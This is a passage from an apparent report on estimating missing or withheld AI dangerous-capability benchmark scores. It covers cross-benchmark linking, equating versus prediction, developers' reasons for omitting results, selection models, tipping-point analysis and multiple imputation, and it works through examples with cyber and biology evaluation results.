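The same reasoning can fill a gap in a developer's own table. In OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 — August Updates*, the updated GPT-5.6 Sol has no result for one of 13 network attack scenarios, Online Retailer. OpenAI left the scenario out of Sol's average and reported 83.3%, or 10 of 12. The other four models in the table all passed Online Retailer, including GPT-5.6 Luna, which failed five other scenarios. Sol would very probably have passed it too, which would make its score 11 of 13, or 84.6%.

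The ability estimate depends on the choice of tasks. CAISI puts GLM-5.2 level with GPT-5.2 on its overall scale, but level with the more recent Claude Opus 4.6 on a separate scale fitted to cyber benchmarks. The cyber scale is better for estimating a missing cyber result, although it uses fewer tasks.

ExploitBench also fits poorly with the assumption that task results are independent once we know a model's ability, because a model that never reaches the faulty code cannot go on to read or write the program's memory. Treating the 656 milestones (16 for each of 41 vulnerabilities) as separate tasks would make the benchmark look much more informative than it is.

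### Joining benchmarks without results for each task

CAISI has every model's result on every task it ran, but outsiders usually have only one overall score per benchmark. Epoch AI's *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) describes a method that needs nothing more. Model *m* has a capability C(m), and benchmark *b* has a difficulty D(b) and a slope α(b). The expected score is

1 / (1 + e^−α(b)(C(m) − D(b)))

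The slope describes how quickly scores rise with capability. A benchmark whose tasks are similarly hard has a steep slope, because models go from failing most of them to passing most within a narrow range of capability. If the tasks range from trivial to nearly impossible, the slope is shallow.

Two benchmarks can share a scale even if no model was tested on both. If some models were tested on benchmarks A and B, and others on B and C, the results on B place all the models on one scale. This lets Epoch AI compare old models with new ones even though few benchmarks suit both. But errors add up along the chain, so a link through three benchmarks is less certain than a direct one.

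The method also shows when a constant offset is enough. On the logit scale, a model's expected score on benchmark B is a straight-line function of its score on A, with slope α(B)/α(A). If α(A) and α(B) are equal, the line has slope 1 and the expected scores differ by the same number of logits for every model. This should be nearly true when two evaluators run the same questions. With different tests, we have to estimate the slope as well as the offset, which takes more anchors.

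Epoch AI also publishes the Cyber-ECI, an index for cyber benchmarks alone. It helped resolve a disagreement about whether Mythos Preview was much better than GPT-5.5. Both models scored close to the maximum on many of the tests that people first used to compare them. One percentage point corresponds to 60 points on CAISI's scale at a score of 97%, but only 7 at a score of 50%. Newer benchmarks that leave more room for higher scores, including ExploitBench, showed the gap between the models.

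Both methods describe a model's capability with a single number, while BenchPress uses two factors. A single number requires less data, but it implies that a model that beats another on one benchmark should beat it on all of them, apart from chance.

### Equating and predicting

Specialists in educational testing distinguish between equating two forms of one test and predicting scores on one test from scores on another. An exam board that writes a new paper each year to the same specification equates the papers by adjusting marks for small differences in difficulty, so that a mark means the same thing whichever paper a candidate sat. Predicting a pupil's physics mark from their mathematics mark is also useful, but no exam board would award a physics qualification based on that prediction.

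In 2000, Neil Dorans and Paul Holland set out the usual requirements for equating scores from two forms of a test. The forms must measure the same thing with the same reliability. The conversion must work equally well in both directions and be the same for every group of test-takers, and a candidate should have no reason to prefer one form. OpenAI's network scenarios come close to meeting these requirements. Between cards, OpenAI reduced the set from 15 scenarios to 13 by dropping two that GPT-5.3-Codex, GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5 had all passed. This lowered GPT-5.4's pass rate from 73.3% to 69.2%, although none of its results had changed. Because the remaining scenarios are the same, anyone can recalculate the old scores exactly on the new set.

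Prediction requires only that two tests be correlated, but it has two weaknesses that equating avoids. The relation between the tests may differ between groups, so a rule learned from one developer's models can fail for another's. Predictions also shrink towards the average. If two tests have a correlation of 0.8, a model two standard deviations above average on one is predicted to score only 1.6 standard deviations above average on the other. This is the best guess for a typical model with that score, but it will be too low for a model that is exceptional at both, and the missing results of such models are often the ones that matter most.

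Predicting one test's scores from another's is not the same as equating the tests, however much data is available. In 1999, a committee of the US National Research Council concluded that it was not feasible to make the country's many state and commercial school tests comparable by putting them on a single scale, even though millions of pupils had taken them. AI evaluators are trying to do something similar with data from a few dozen models.

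### A prediction that missed by 17 points

CAISI's report on GLM-5.2 contains enough data to try predicting scores on one cyber test from results on another. Suppose GPT-5.5's CTF-Archive score were missing and we wanted to estimate it from ExploitBench.

| Model | ExploitBench | CTF-Archive |
|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | 21.4% | 39.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 38.1% | 48.4% |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 57.2% | 65.6% |
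| GPT-5.5 | 40.7% | to be estimated |

The first three models are the anchors. Fitting a straight line to their logits by least squares gives

logit(CTF-Archive) = 0.39 + 0.68 × logit(ExploitBench)

GPT-5.5's ExploitBench score has a logit of −0.38, so its predicted logit on CTF-Archive is 0.39 − 0.26 = 0.13, or 53%. CAISI measured 70.5%, so the prediction was 17 points too low. GPT-5.5's actual odds of success were about twice the predicted odds.

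We could not have predicted the miss from the fit, since the line passes within about three points of every anchor and the correlation is 0.98. Sampling error is too small to explain the miss, because the measured score has a standard error of 2.7 points. Forcing the slope to 1, as the offset method does, changes the prediction by only a point, to 54%.

More likely, the two tests measure different strengths. ExploitBench gives credit for partial progress against a single piece of software, while CTF-Archive counts only finished challenges. GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8 score within three points of each other on ExploitBench but 22 points apart on CTF-Archive. GPT-5.5 also did about as well as Mythos Preview on AISI's narrow cyber tasks but scored far below it on ExploitBench. Two of the three anchors came from Anthropic and none from OpenAI, so the line could not reflect a strength particular to OpenAI's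 models.

The high correlation was also weak evidence. A straight line has two parameters, so three anchors leave only one independent piece of information about the scatter around it. If we used the normal distribution's multiplier of 1.96, the 95% interval would be 45% to 62%, and the true score would fall well outside it. With the correct multiplier of 12.7, the interval is 11% to 91%, which contains the true score but is too wide to be useful.

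Adding GPT-5.5 as a fourth anchor leaves the interval for the next prediction about as wide, because the multiplier falls to 4.3 but the scatter around the line triples. Prediction also differs from equating because converting a score to the other benchmark and back doesn't recover the original. If we use the four models to predict Mythos Preview's CTF-Archive score from its 57.2% on ExploitBench, then estimate ExploitBench from that prediction, we get 50%, whereas equating would return 57.2%.

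We could also have predicted from a different test. CAISI ran two software benchmarks on the same models: PortBench, in which a model rewrites command-line tools in another programming language, and SWE-bench Verified. The next table uses the same three anchors and adds DeepSeek V4 Pro, which has no ExploitBench score, as a further check.

| Predicted from | GPT-5.5 on CTF-Archive | DeepSeek V4 Pro on CTF-Archive |
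|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench | 53% | – |
| PortBench | 63% | 40% |
| SWE-bench Verified | 45% | 36% |
| CAISI's result | 70.5% | 32% (imputed) |

For GPT-5.5, PortBench, a software test, predicts better than ExploitBench, a cyber test, while SWE-bench Verified predicts much worse. For DeepSeek, SWE-bench Verified predicts better than PortBench. A benchmark's subject is therefore a poor guide to how well it predicts, and four or five models are too few to establish which benchmark predicts best. Reporting only the PortBench estimate after seeing the actual score would make the method look more accurate than it is.

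### Assumptions behind the estimate, and how to test them

An offset or a fitted line works only if both scores measure the same skill. They almost certainly do if both tests use the same questions in the same format. If the tests differ, an evaluator can rank many models on each and check whether the rankings agree. With results for individual tasks, the evaluator can also fit a single ability per model and compare the actual results with the fitted predictions. If a model does better than predicted on most reverse-engineering tasks and worse on most web attacks, the tests measure at least two skills and need separate scales.

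Both scores must also describe the same version of the model. The most direct check is to rerun the outside tests on the released model and report any differences, as SecureBio planned to do for GPT-5.5. If the developer has published results for both versions, readers can compare them. The July and August versions of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol scored 43.5% and 44.1% on a protocol test, and 96.7% and 97.1% on capture-the-flag challenges. Using one version's score in place of the other's would introduce little error on these tests. However, the capture-the-flag scores are too close to the maximum to reveal much, and the two versions could still differ on harder tasks.

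The developer and the outside evaluator can use different elicitation, as long as the difference affects every model's score in the same way. Evaluators can test this by running two or more models under both set-ups. For example, the ExploitBench leaderboard compares runs with occasional hints to fully autonomous runs. Without hints, Mythos Preview's score fell by 2 percentage points, while the score for GPT-5.5, running in Codex, fell by 8. An offset measured on Mythos Preview would therefore have left GPT-5.5's score off by about 6 points.

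We can test whether an offset is stable across developers and generations by leaving out each anchor in turn and predicting it from the rest. For the three cyber anchors, this gives errors of about 5 points for Opus 4.8, 8 for Mythos Preview and 9 for GLM-5.2. These errors would have been a better warning than the fit of the line, although the eventual error for GPT-5.5 was about twice as large. With more anchors, a better test would leave out all of one developer's models at once, or all models released after a given date, because the missing score usually belongs to a newer model.

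The anchors should also have scores both above and below the new model's. GPT-5.5 met this condition because its ExploitBench score was between those of GLM-5.2 and Mythos Preview. Small errors in the slope matter much more when a model scores outside the anchors' range. For a model that scores 40% on ExploitBench, a line through GLM-5.2 and Opus 4.8 and a line through Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview predict CTF-Archive scores within a point of each other. For a model that scores 80%, one line predicts 69% and the other 84%.

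A perfect score, such as the 100% that OpenAI reports for GPT-6 Astra on ExploitBench, has no finite logit. A common remedy is to add half a success and half a failure before converting. Astra's logit is then 7.2 if we count 656 milestones, but 4.4 if we count 41 vulnerabilities. This choice of unit would change any offset by 2.8 logits, so Astra cannot serve as an anchor on this test, and its score can only support a lower bound.

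Finally, neither test should favour one family of models. Analysts can check for this by looking at whether models from the same developer tend to fall on the same side of the fitted line, and by including at least one anchor from the new model's family. A developer can introduce this bias through the way it builds a test. OpenAI chose the 63 challenges in its newer capture-the-flag set partly because GPT-5.3-Codex had rarely solved them. Some of those failures were probably bad luck, and others reflect weaknesses that related OpenAI models may share. GPT-5.3-Codex would therefore be a misleading anchor for that test, and a rival company's model could score higher on it than expected from its general cyber ability.

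## When a result is withheld because of what it shows

The offsets and fitted lines described so far come from scores that developers chose to publish. If we use them to estimate a missing result, we assume that results are missing at random. *The Measurement Revolution?* (2026), a paper on using AI to label data for research, makes the same assumption about items without a verified label. Researchers can make that assumption true by verifying a random sample of items. Developers don't pick the results in a system card at random, so the size and direction of the error depend on why they leave results out.

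### Why developers leave results out

Some results could help an attacker or show malicious users which abilities are worth looking for. So far, this concern has mostly kept task details and methods out of public reports. AISI and SecureBio withhold such material but still publish scores.

Competition can also keep evidence private. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview reports that the company's models had begun to improve faster and argues that human research, not help from AI, was the reason. The most direct evidence comes from interviews with the people who made the advances. Anthropic acknowledges that this is the evidence it can least substantiate in public, because the details are "research-sensitive". It gave external reviewers more information. Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) has a similar reservation about proprietary information, which applies even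 to what the company tells governments about a dangerous model.

Embarrassment is the hardest reason to document, because a company that hides a result successfully leaves no public trace. McCaslin and colleagues draw their clearest cases from other industries. The drug company Merck, for example, obscured worrying data about its painkiller Vioxx for five years before the drug left the market. In AI, they point to companies that tested several variants of a model to do well on a general benchmark, and warn that similar practices might spread to safety tests.

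Developers also run out of time. McCaslin and colleagues describe in-house teams and outside evaluators working under intense pressure from commercial schedules. In one outside test of Mythos Preview's ability to do AI research, time limits restricted how many experiments the model could run.

Developers sometimes omit a result because of a problem with the test. Anthropic left three kinds of chemical and biological test out of the Mythos Preview card: tests that Claude Opus 4.5 had already saturated, a set of "creative biology" questions that expert red-teaming had replaced, and a set of computational biology tasks with suspected faults in the instructions and scoring. OpenAI, by contrast, published GPT-6 Astra's 100% score on ExploitBench, but it was concerned that the model had seen the answers, so it also built a private version of the benchmark from 20 more recent vulnerabilities.

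Finally, a developer may see little point in measuring a capability it has already guarded against. Anthropic's policy allows it to go into less detail on whether a model has crossed a threshold once it has safeguards in place for that threshold.

| Reason | Scores most likely to be missing | Error if we assume they are missing at random |
|---|---|---|
| Hazard | High ones | Estimate too low |
| Competition | Depends on what the company is protecting | Either direction |
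| Embarrassment | High on dangerous capability tests, low on general benchmarks | Too low on the former, too high on the latter |
| Lack of time | No pattern, unless stronger models take longer to test | Little, or somewhat too low |
| Saturated test | Those near the maximum | Too low, unless the anchors include similar scores |
| Contaminated benchmark | Those inflated by leaked answers | Too low for the score, but perhaps not for the ability |
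| Faulty test | No clear pattern | No clear direction |
| Model already treated as above the threshold | Mostly high ones | Too low, unless we account for the verdict |

Most of these errors make the estimate too low. The main exceptions come from competition and embarrassment, and the direction of the error from embarrassment depends on what a high score would mean for the company.

### When a high score is bad news

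A high score on a dangerous capability test can delay a model's release, whereas a high score on a mathematics or coding benchmark helps to sell it. OpenAI announced on 7 August 2026, in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities*, that it could not rule out that Astra had reached the Critical level. It paused internal work on Astra that did not meet its new security requirements. By 1 September, it had delayed parts of the model's development and release for several weeks. Anthropic decided not to make Mythos Preview generally available, largely because of its cyber capabilities, although the company's safety policy did not require this.

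Both companies disclosed their alarming findings. OpenAI announced its conclusion about Astra the day after reaching it, though it gave no scores until September. An August estimate based on GPT-5.6 Sol's 76.5% on ExploitBench would have been too low, and the announcement was a reason to raise it. However, we can't tell from these two cases how often companies hide alarming results, because outsiders only learn about the ones that companies disclose.

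In cybersecurity, a company that sells its model to security teams has a commercial reason to publish a high score, even if it must then add safeguards. A high score on a test of work with pathogens is less obviously useful for sales, so there is more reason to suspect that a missing biology result was withheld because it was high.

### Whether silence reveals bad news

The economists Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom each published an argument in 1981 that companies cannot gain from hiding bad results. Suppose dangerous capability scores are spread evenly between 0 and 100, and lower scores are better. If readers assumed that a silent developer's score was the average, 50, every developer with a score below 50 would do better by publishing. Readers would then realise that the silent developers all scored between 50 and 100, with an average of 75. Every developer below 75 would then want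 to publish, which would raise the average of the rest to 87.5. This would continue until only a developer with the worst possible score had nothing to gain from publishing.

The argument needs four premises, and each of them at least partly fails for system cards.

- **The developer has the result, and readers know it.** Developers skip some tests, and outsiders often can't tell a test that nobody ran from one with an unpublished result. Ronald Dye showed in 1985 that this uncertainty is enough to let some companies hide bad news.
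- **Publishing is free and truthful.** Results can reveal hazardous or commercially valuable information, and Robert Verrecchia showed in 1983 that such costs also stop the process partway. An honest score can also mislead. A developer that makes little effort to bring out a model's abilities will get a reassuringly low score without lying.
- **Everyone agrees which results are good news.** A regulator may welcome a low cyber score while a customer sees a weak product.
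- **Readers notice the silence and assume the worst.** System cards run to hundreds of pages and the set of tests changes with each one, so many readers won't notice that a result is missing.

The first premise makes a large difference to the estimate. Suppose outside scores suggest that a withheld score is about 50%, with a normal distribution and a standard deviation of 10 points. The developer publishes any result up to 60% and hides anything higher. If we know it ran the test, silence means the score is above 60%, and the estimate rises to about 65%. If there was only an even chance that it ran the test, most of the silence comes from tests that never took place:

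- no test: 0.5
- a test with a score above 60%: 0.5 × 0.159 = 0.079

The chance that the developer is hiding a high score is therefore 0.079/0.579, or about 14%, so the estimate rises only from 50% to 52%. If the developer also hid scores below 40% because they made its product look weak, the two effects would cancel and the estimate would stay at 50%.

A missing result is most informative when the developer reported the same test in its previous card, evidently still runs it, and gives no reason for leaving it out. It provides little information if the developer has never reported that test.

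### Bounds without assumptions

If we don't know why a result is missing, we can still find the range it must lie in. We fill the gap first with the lowest possible value and then with the highest, and report both answers. The economist Charles Manski developed this approach from the late 1980s. The ranges for refused questions in SecureBio's tests are bounds of this kind.

Bounds can be narrow when only part of a test is missing. Anthropic ran only 35 of the 40 Cybench challenges because of infrastructure limits, and Mythos Preview solved all 35 in every trial. Its score on the full benchmark must be between 87.5% (35/40) and 100%, regardless of how hard the five missing challenges were.

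If the whole test is missing, the bounds are 0% and 100%. A published verdict can narrow them, but only if we know how the developer derived it from the scores. OpenAI rated all three GPT-5.6 models High for biological and chemical risk, based partly on four tests, each with its own threshold.

| Test | Threshold | Best score from a GPT-5.6 model |
|---|---|---|
| Virology troubleshooting | 31% | 55.5% |
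| Errors in published lab protocols | 54% | 43.5% |
| Tacit laboratory knowledge | 80% | 84.1% |
| Errors in unpublished lab protocols | 36.4% | 48.0% |

Suppose the score for published protocols were missing. A reader could still work out that it was at most 54% from the other three scores and OpenAI's disclosure that three of the four tests were above their thresholds. A reader who instead took the High rating to mean that the best model passed every threshold would wrongly put the score between 54% and 100%. A count of thresholds passed can therefore be more informative than the overall rating. OpenAI also considered red-teaming, outside tests and laboratory studies when deciding on the rating, and called its decision precautionary.

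A score can also reach a threshold without changing the developer's conclusion. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1, a helpful-only version of the model scored within the range associated with the company's Tier 2 threshold for harmful manipulation. Anthropic classified the result as inconclusive because the test seemed saturated and used simulated people as targets. If the card had given only that classification, readers might have assumed the score was below the range.

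Google may use expert judgement and other information, as well as test results, in its alert thresholds. If a model reaches an alert threshold but Google judges the model to be far from the critical level, Google may change the threshold. Readers then learn little from being told that a later model stayed below an alert threshold, unless Google also publishes the threshold that applied.

A larger model's results may also give an upper bound for smaller models in the same family. Sol produced no critical exploits in OpenAI's hardest vulnerability test, so OpenAI ruled out the Critical level for the smaller Terra and Luna, which had done worse than Sol on capture-the-flag challenges. That is reasonable for cyber, but the larger model does not score higher on every test. Terra got the highest score on tacit laboratory knowledge once OpenAI counted refusals as successes, so Sol's result would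 have been too low an upper bound for Terra.

Even when a developer publishes both a lower and an upper bound, we sometimes can't tell whether the model reached a threshold. On tacit laboratory knowledge, GPT-5.4 scored 65% before OpenAI adjusted for refusals and 83.8% after, and the threshold is 80%. To decide which side of the threshold is more likely, we need an assumption about the missing answers.

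### Modelling the decision to publish

The economist James Heckman proposed a way to estimate that assumption from data in 1979. His model has two equations, one for whether a result appears and one for the result itself:

- a result appears if z + u > 0
- score = f(x) + ε

Here *z* summarises the known influences on publication, and f(x) is the score we would predict from other evidence. The terms *u* and *ε* are the unexplained parts of the two equations. Heckman assumed that both are normally distributed, with correlation *ρ*. If *ρ* is zero, results are missing at random. If it is negative, a model that scores higher than predicted is less likely to have its result published.

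The model gives the average difference between withheld and published scores with the same predictors:

δ = −ρσ × φ(z) / [Φ(z)(1 − Φ(z))]

where σ is the standard deviation of ε, Φ(z) is the probability that a result appears, and φ(z) is the height of the normal curve at *z*. Suppose developers publish 80% of results, σ is 0.4 logits and *ρ* is −0.5. Then δ = 0.5 × 0.4 × 0.28/(0.8 × 0.2), or 0.35 logits. An estimate of 53% based on published scores would rise to about 62%.

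*ρ* is hard to estimate because nobody has observed the withheld scores. The model works well only if some variable affects whether a result appears but not the score itself. Howe (2026), in *Heckman-Corrected Epistemic Uncertainty*, measured how much this matters, using artificial data with a strong correlation between selection and outcome. In the region where selection had hidden most of the outcomes, Howe checked how often intervals meant to contain the true value 90% of the time did so.

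| Method | With a variable that affects selection alone | Without one |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary neural networks | 64.4% | 28.8% |
| Heckman correction in two steps | 88.9% | 40.3% |

A second version of the correction, which fits both equations together, reached 84.7% even without such a variable, but only because its intervals were very wide. Its central estimates were still badly wrong, and it estimated the correlation at 0.14 when the true value was 0.9.

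Howe also fitted the model to public tables of AI benchmark results, where authors had chosen which benchmarks to report. The data included no variable that affected only whether a result was reported. In 8 of the 13 fits, the estimated correlation went to its limit of plus or minus 1, a standard sign that the data can't determine it. The other five estimates differed in sign. For two related image benchmarks, the correlation was 0.87, which suggests that authors tended to report unexpectedly good results. For machine translation, it was −0.90, which suggests the opposite.

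Howe suggests conference page limits and dataset release dates as variables that might affect only whether a result is reported. An equivalent for system cards is hard to find. A new disclosure law changes what companies publish regardless of any one model's score, but it applies to every model released after a certain date, and later models are usually more capable. There is also far too little data. Howe's simulations used 2,000 data points, while a dangerous capability test may have comparable scores for fewer than ten models. With so few scores, a selection model can show what a given *ρ* would imply, but it can't reliably estimate *ρ*.

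### How large a shift would change the conclusion

A sensitivity analysis avoids estimating *ρ*. We choose a range of values for δ, the shift between withheld and published scores, add each to the imputed logit, and look for the value at which the conclusion changes. Statisticians call this a tipping-point analysis and use it in clinical trials when patients drop out for reasons that may be related to their health.

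Take the 53% that we imputed for GPT-5.5 on CTF-Archive from its ExploitBench score, and suppose that a score of 70% or more would call for stronger safeguards. This threshold is only an illustration. The imputed logit is 0.13 and the logit of 70% is 0.85, so the tipping point is

δ = 0.85 − 0.13 = 0.72

A shift of 0.72 multiplies the odds of success by e^0.72, or about 2.1. So the conclusion that the model is below the threshold holds unless the actual odds of success are about twice those estimated from the published scores.

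A score can exceed the threshold even when the central estimate does not. The last column of the table uses an illustrative standard deviation of 0.4 for the imputed logit.

| Shift in logits | Central estimate | Chance that the score is above 70% |
|---|---|---|
| −0.50 | 41% | Under 1% |
| 0 | 53% | 4% |
| +0.25 | 59% | 12% |
| +0.50 | 65% | 29% |
| +0.72 | 70% | 50% |
| +1.00 | 76% | 76% |

Someone who wants to be at least 90% sure that the model is below the threshold could accept a shift of at most about 0.2 logits, much less than the tipping point.

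Differences from earlier comparisons give a sense of how large a realistic shift might be, which the calculation does not show. They were 0.13 to 0.30 logits for OpenAI's Pro options on most biology tests, 0.61 to 0.98 for the easier virology format, and 1.3 for Z.ai's extra cyber training on ExploitBench. A shift of 0.72 is therefore large but well within the range of observed differences.

Heckman's formula can put a rough ceiling on the part of the shift that comes from selective publication. With σ at 0.4 logits and one result in five withheld, even a perfect correlation gives a shift of only 0.70 logits, just short of the tipping point. If developers withhold only one result in twenty, fewer estimates are affected, but the ceiling rises to about 0.87 logits because the few missing results could all be extreme.

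Imputed values can be wrong even without selective publication. Nobody withheld CAISI's result for GPT-5.5, yet it was 0.74 logits above the imputed value, just past the tipping point. An estimate should therefore include an allowance for selective publication in addition to the prediction's ordinary uncertainty.

Which shifts to test depends partly on why the result is probably missing. If a developer dropped a faulty test, small shifts in both directions are enough. If it stopped reporting a biology test without explanation after years of rising scores, the analysis should include large positive shifts. Choosing the range before calculating the tipping point prevents the analyst from setting the range to exclude it.

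### Multiple imputation

Imputed scores often go into further calculations, such as the trend in a capability over time. If we insert a single number and treat it as measured, the trend will look more certain than it is. Donald Rubin's solution, multiple imputation, works in three steps:

1. Draw *M* plausible values for the missing score from its estimated distribution, which gives *M* complete sets of data.
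2. Run the same analysis on each set.
3. Average the *M* results and combine their uncertainties.

The total variance of the combined result is

T = W + (1 + 1/M)B

*W* is the average variance within each analysis, which is the uncertainty that would remain if we had no missing values. *B* is the variance between the *M* results, which arises because we don't know the missing score. The 1/M term accounts for using a limited number of draws.

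For example, suppose a developer releases four models at equal intervals. The first three score 30%, 40% and 47% on a cyber test, and the fourth has an imputed score of 53% with the same standard deviation of 0.4 logits. If we treat the 53% as measured and fit a straight line, the score rises by 0.32 logits per release with a standard error of only 0.03. With 20 draws, *W* is typically about 0.006 and *B* about 0.014, so

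T = 0.006 + 1.05 × 0.014 ≈ 0.021

and the standard error is 0.14, more than four times as large. The estimated trend is the same, but it is now only about two standard errors from zero instead of ten. With so few models, that is weak evidence of any trend at all.

The newest model in a series strongly influences the slope of the trend line and is also the most likely to lack a published score. Trend lines that use a single imputed score for that model are therefore especially prone to false precision. In this example, the missing score also accounts for part of *W*, because most draws fall further from the line than the central estimate does.

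Multiple imputation does not correct for selective publication. If developers withhold high scores, all 20 draws will tend to be too low. We can add the same shift, δ, to every draw, repeat the analysis for several values of δ, and report how the trend changes. With a shift of 0.72 for the fourth model, the estimated trend increases from 0.32 to 0.54 logits per release.

A method that accurately recovers published benchmark scores may have no advantage in estimating scores that developers chose to withhold. *Imputation of Public Opinion Data with Large Language Models* (2026) compared ten ways to fill in missing survey answers. When answers were missing at random, ranking the methods by either of two measures of how well they reproduced the data gave much the same order as ranking them by absolute error, with correlations of 0.90 and 0.83. When the chance of an answer being missing depended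 on the answer, as it does when developers withhold a score because of what it shows, the correlations fell to 0.08 and 0.01.

### What to record with an imputed score

Someone copying an imputed score into a table can easily leave out its uncertainty. Others may then use the score as an anchor for further estimates, which counts the same evidence twice. To prevent this, every imputed entry should list its sources and assumptions. Here is what the entry for GPT-5.5 could look like if CAISI had not measured its score.

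| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Status | Imputed, not measured |
| Missing result | GPT-5.5 on CTF-Archive, as CAISI would have scored it |
| Model version | The one CAISI tested on ExploitBench, with filters off and learned refusals on |
| Sources | CAISI's ExploitBench score for GPT-5.5, and its scores on both tests for GLM-5.2, Claude Opus 4.8 and Claude Mythos Preview |
| Method | Straight line fitted to the logits of three anchors |
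| Estimate and 95% interval | 53% (11% to 91%) |
| Shift tested | Central estimate reaches 70% at +0.72 logits |
| Reason for the gap | Unknown |

Even without selective publication, this entry could not support a firm conclusion because its interval includes the 70% threshold, which a reader would not know from the 53% figure alone.

The Evaluation Cards format from Reuel and colleagues could hold most of this information. The cards label each result as first-party, third-party or collaborative, and "imputed" could be a fourth label. They also record the exact subtask and scoring rule behind each score, because two results with the same benchmark name may measure different things. An imputed entry needs the same details, including how the missing score would count refusals.

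Some fields will often be blank. Reuel and colleagues found that 96.5% of the results they collected lacked at least one basic detail needed to reproduce them, such as the sampling settings or the limit on output length. Where a developer and an outside party had both reported a result, the outside parties had filled in 16.6% of these fields and the developers had filled in none. Anyone imputing a result should mark such details as unknown instead of assuming that the two tests used the same settings.

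The entry should also have a date, because both the evidence and the models change. OpenAI warns that scores from its earlier cards are generally not directly comparable with those in the Astra card, since datasets, graders and policies change. If the developer later publishes the missing score, the table should use the measured value, but the old estimate is worth keeping next to it. Comparing the two shows how far off the estimate was for a score that was actually missing, which can't be learned by hiding published scores and estimating them.
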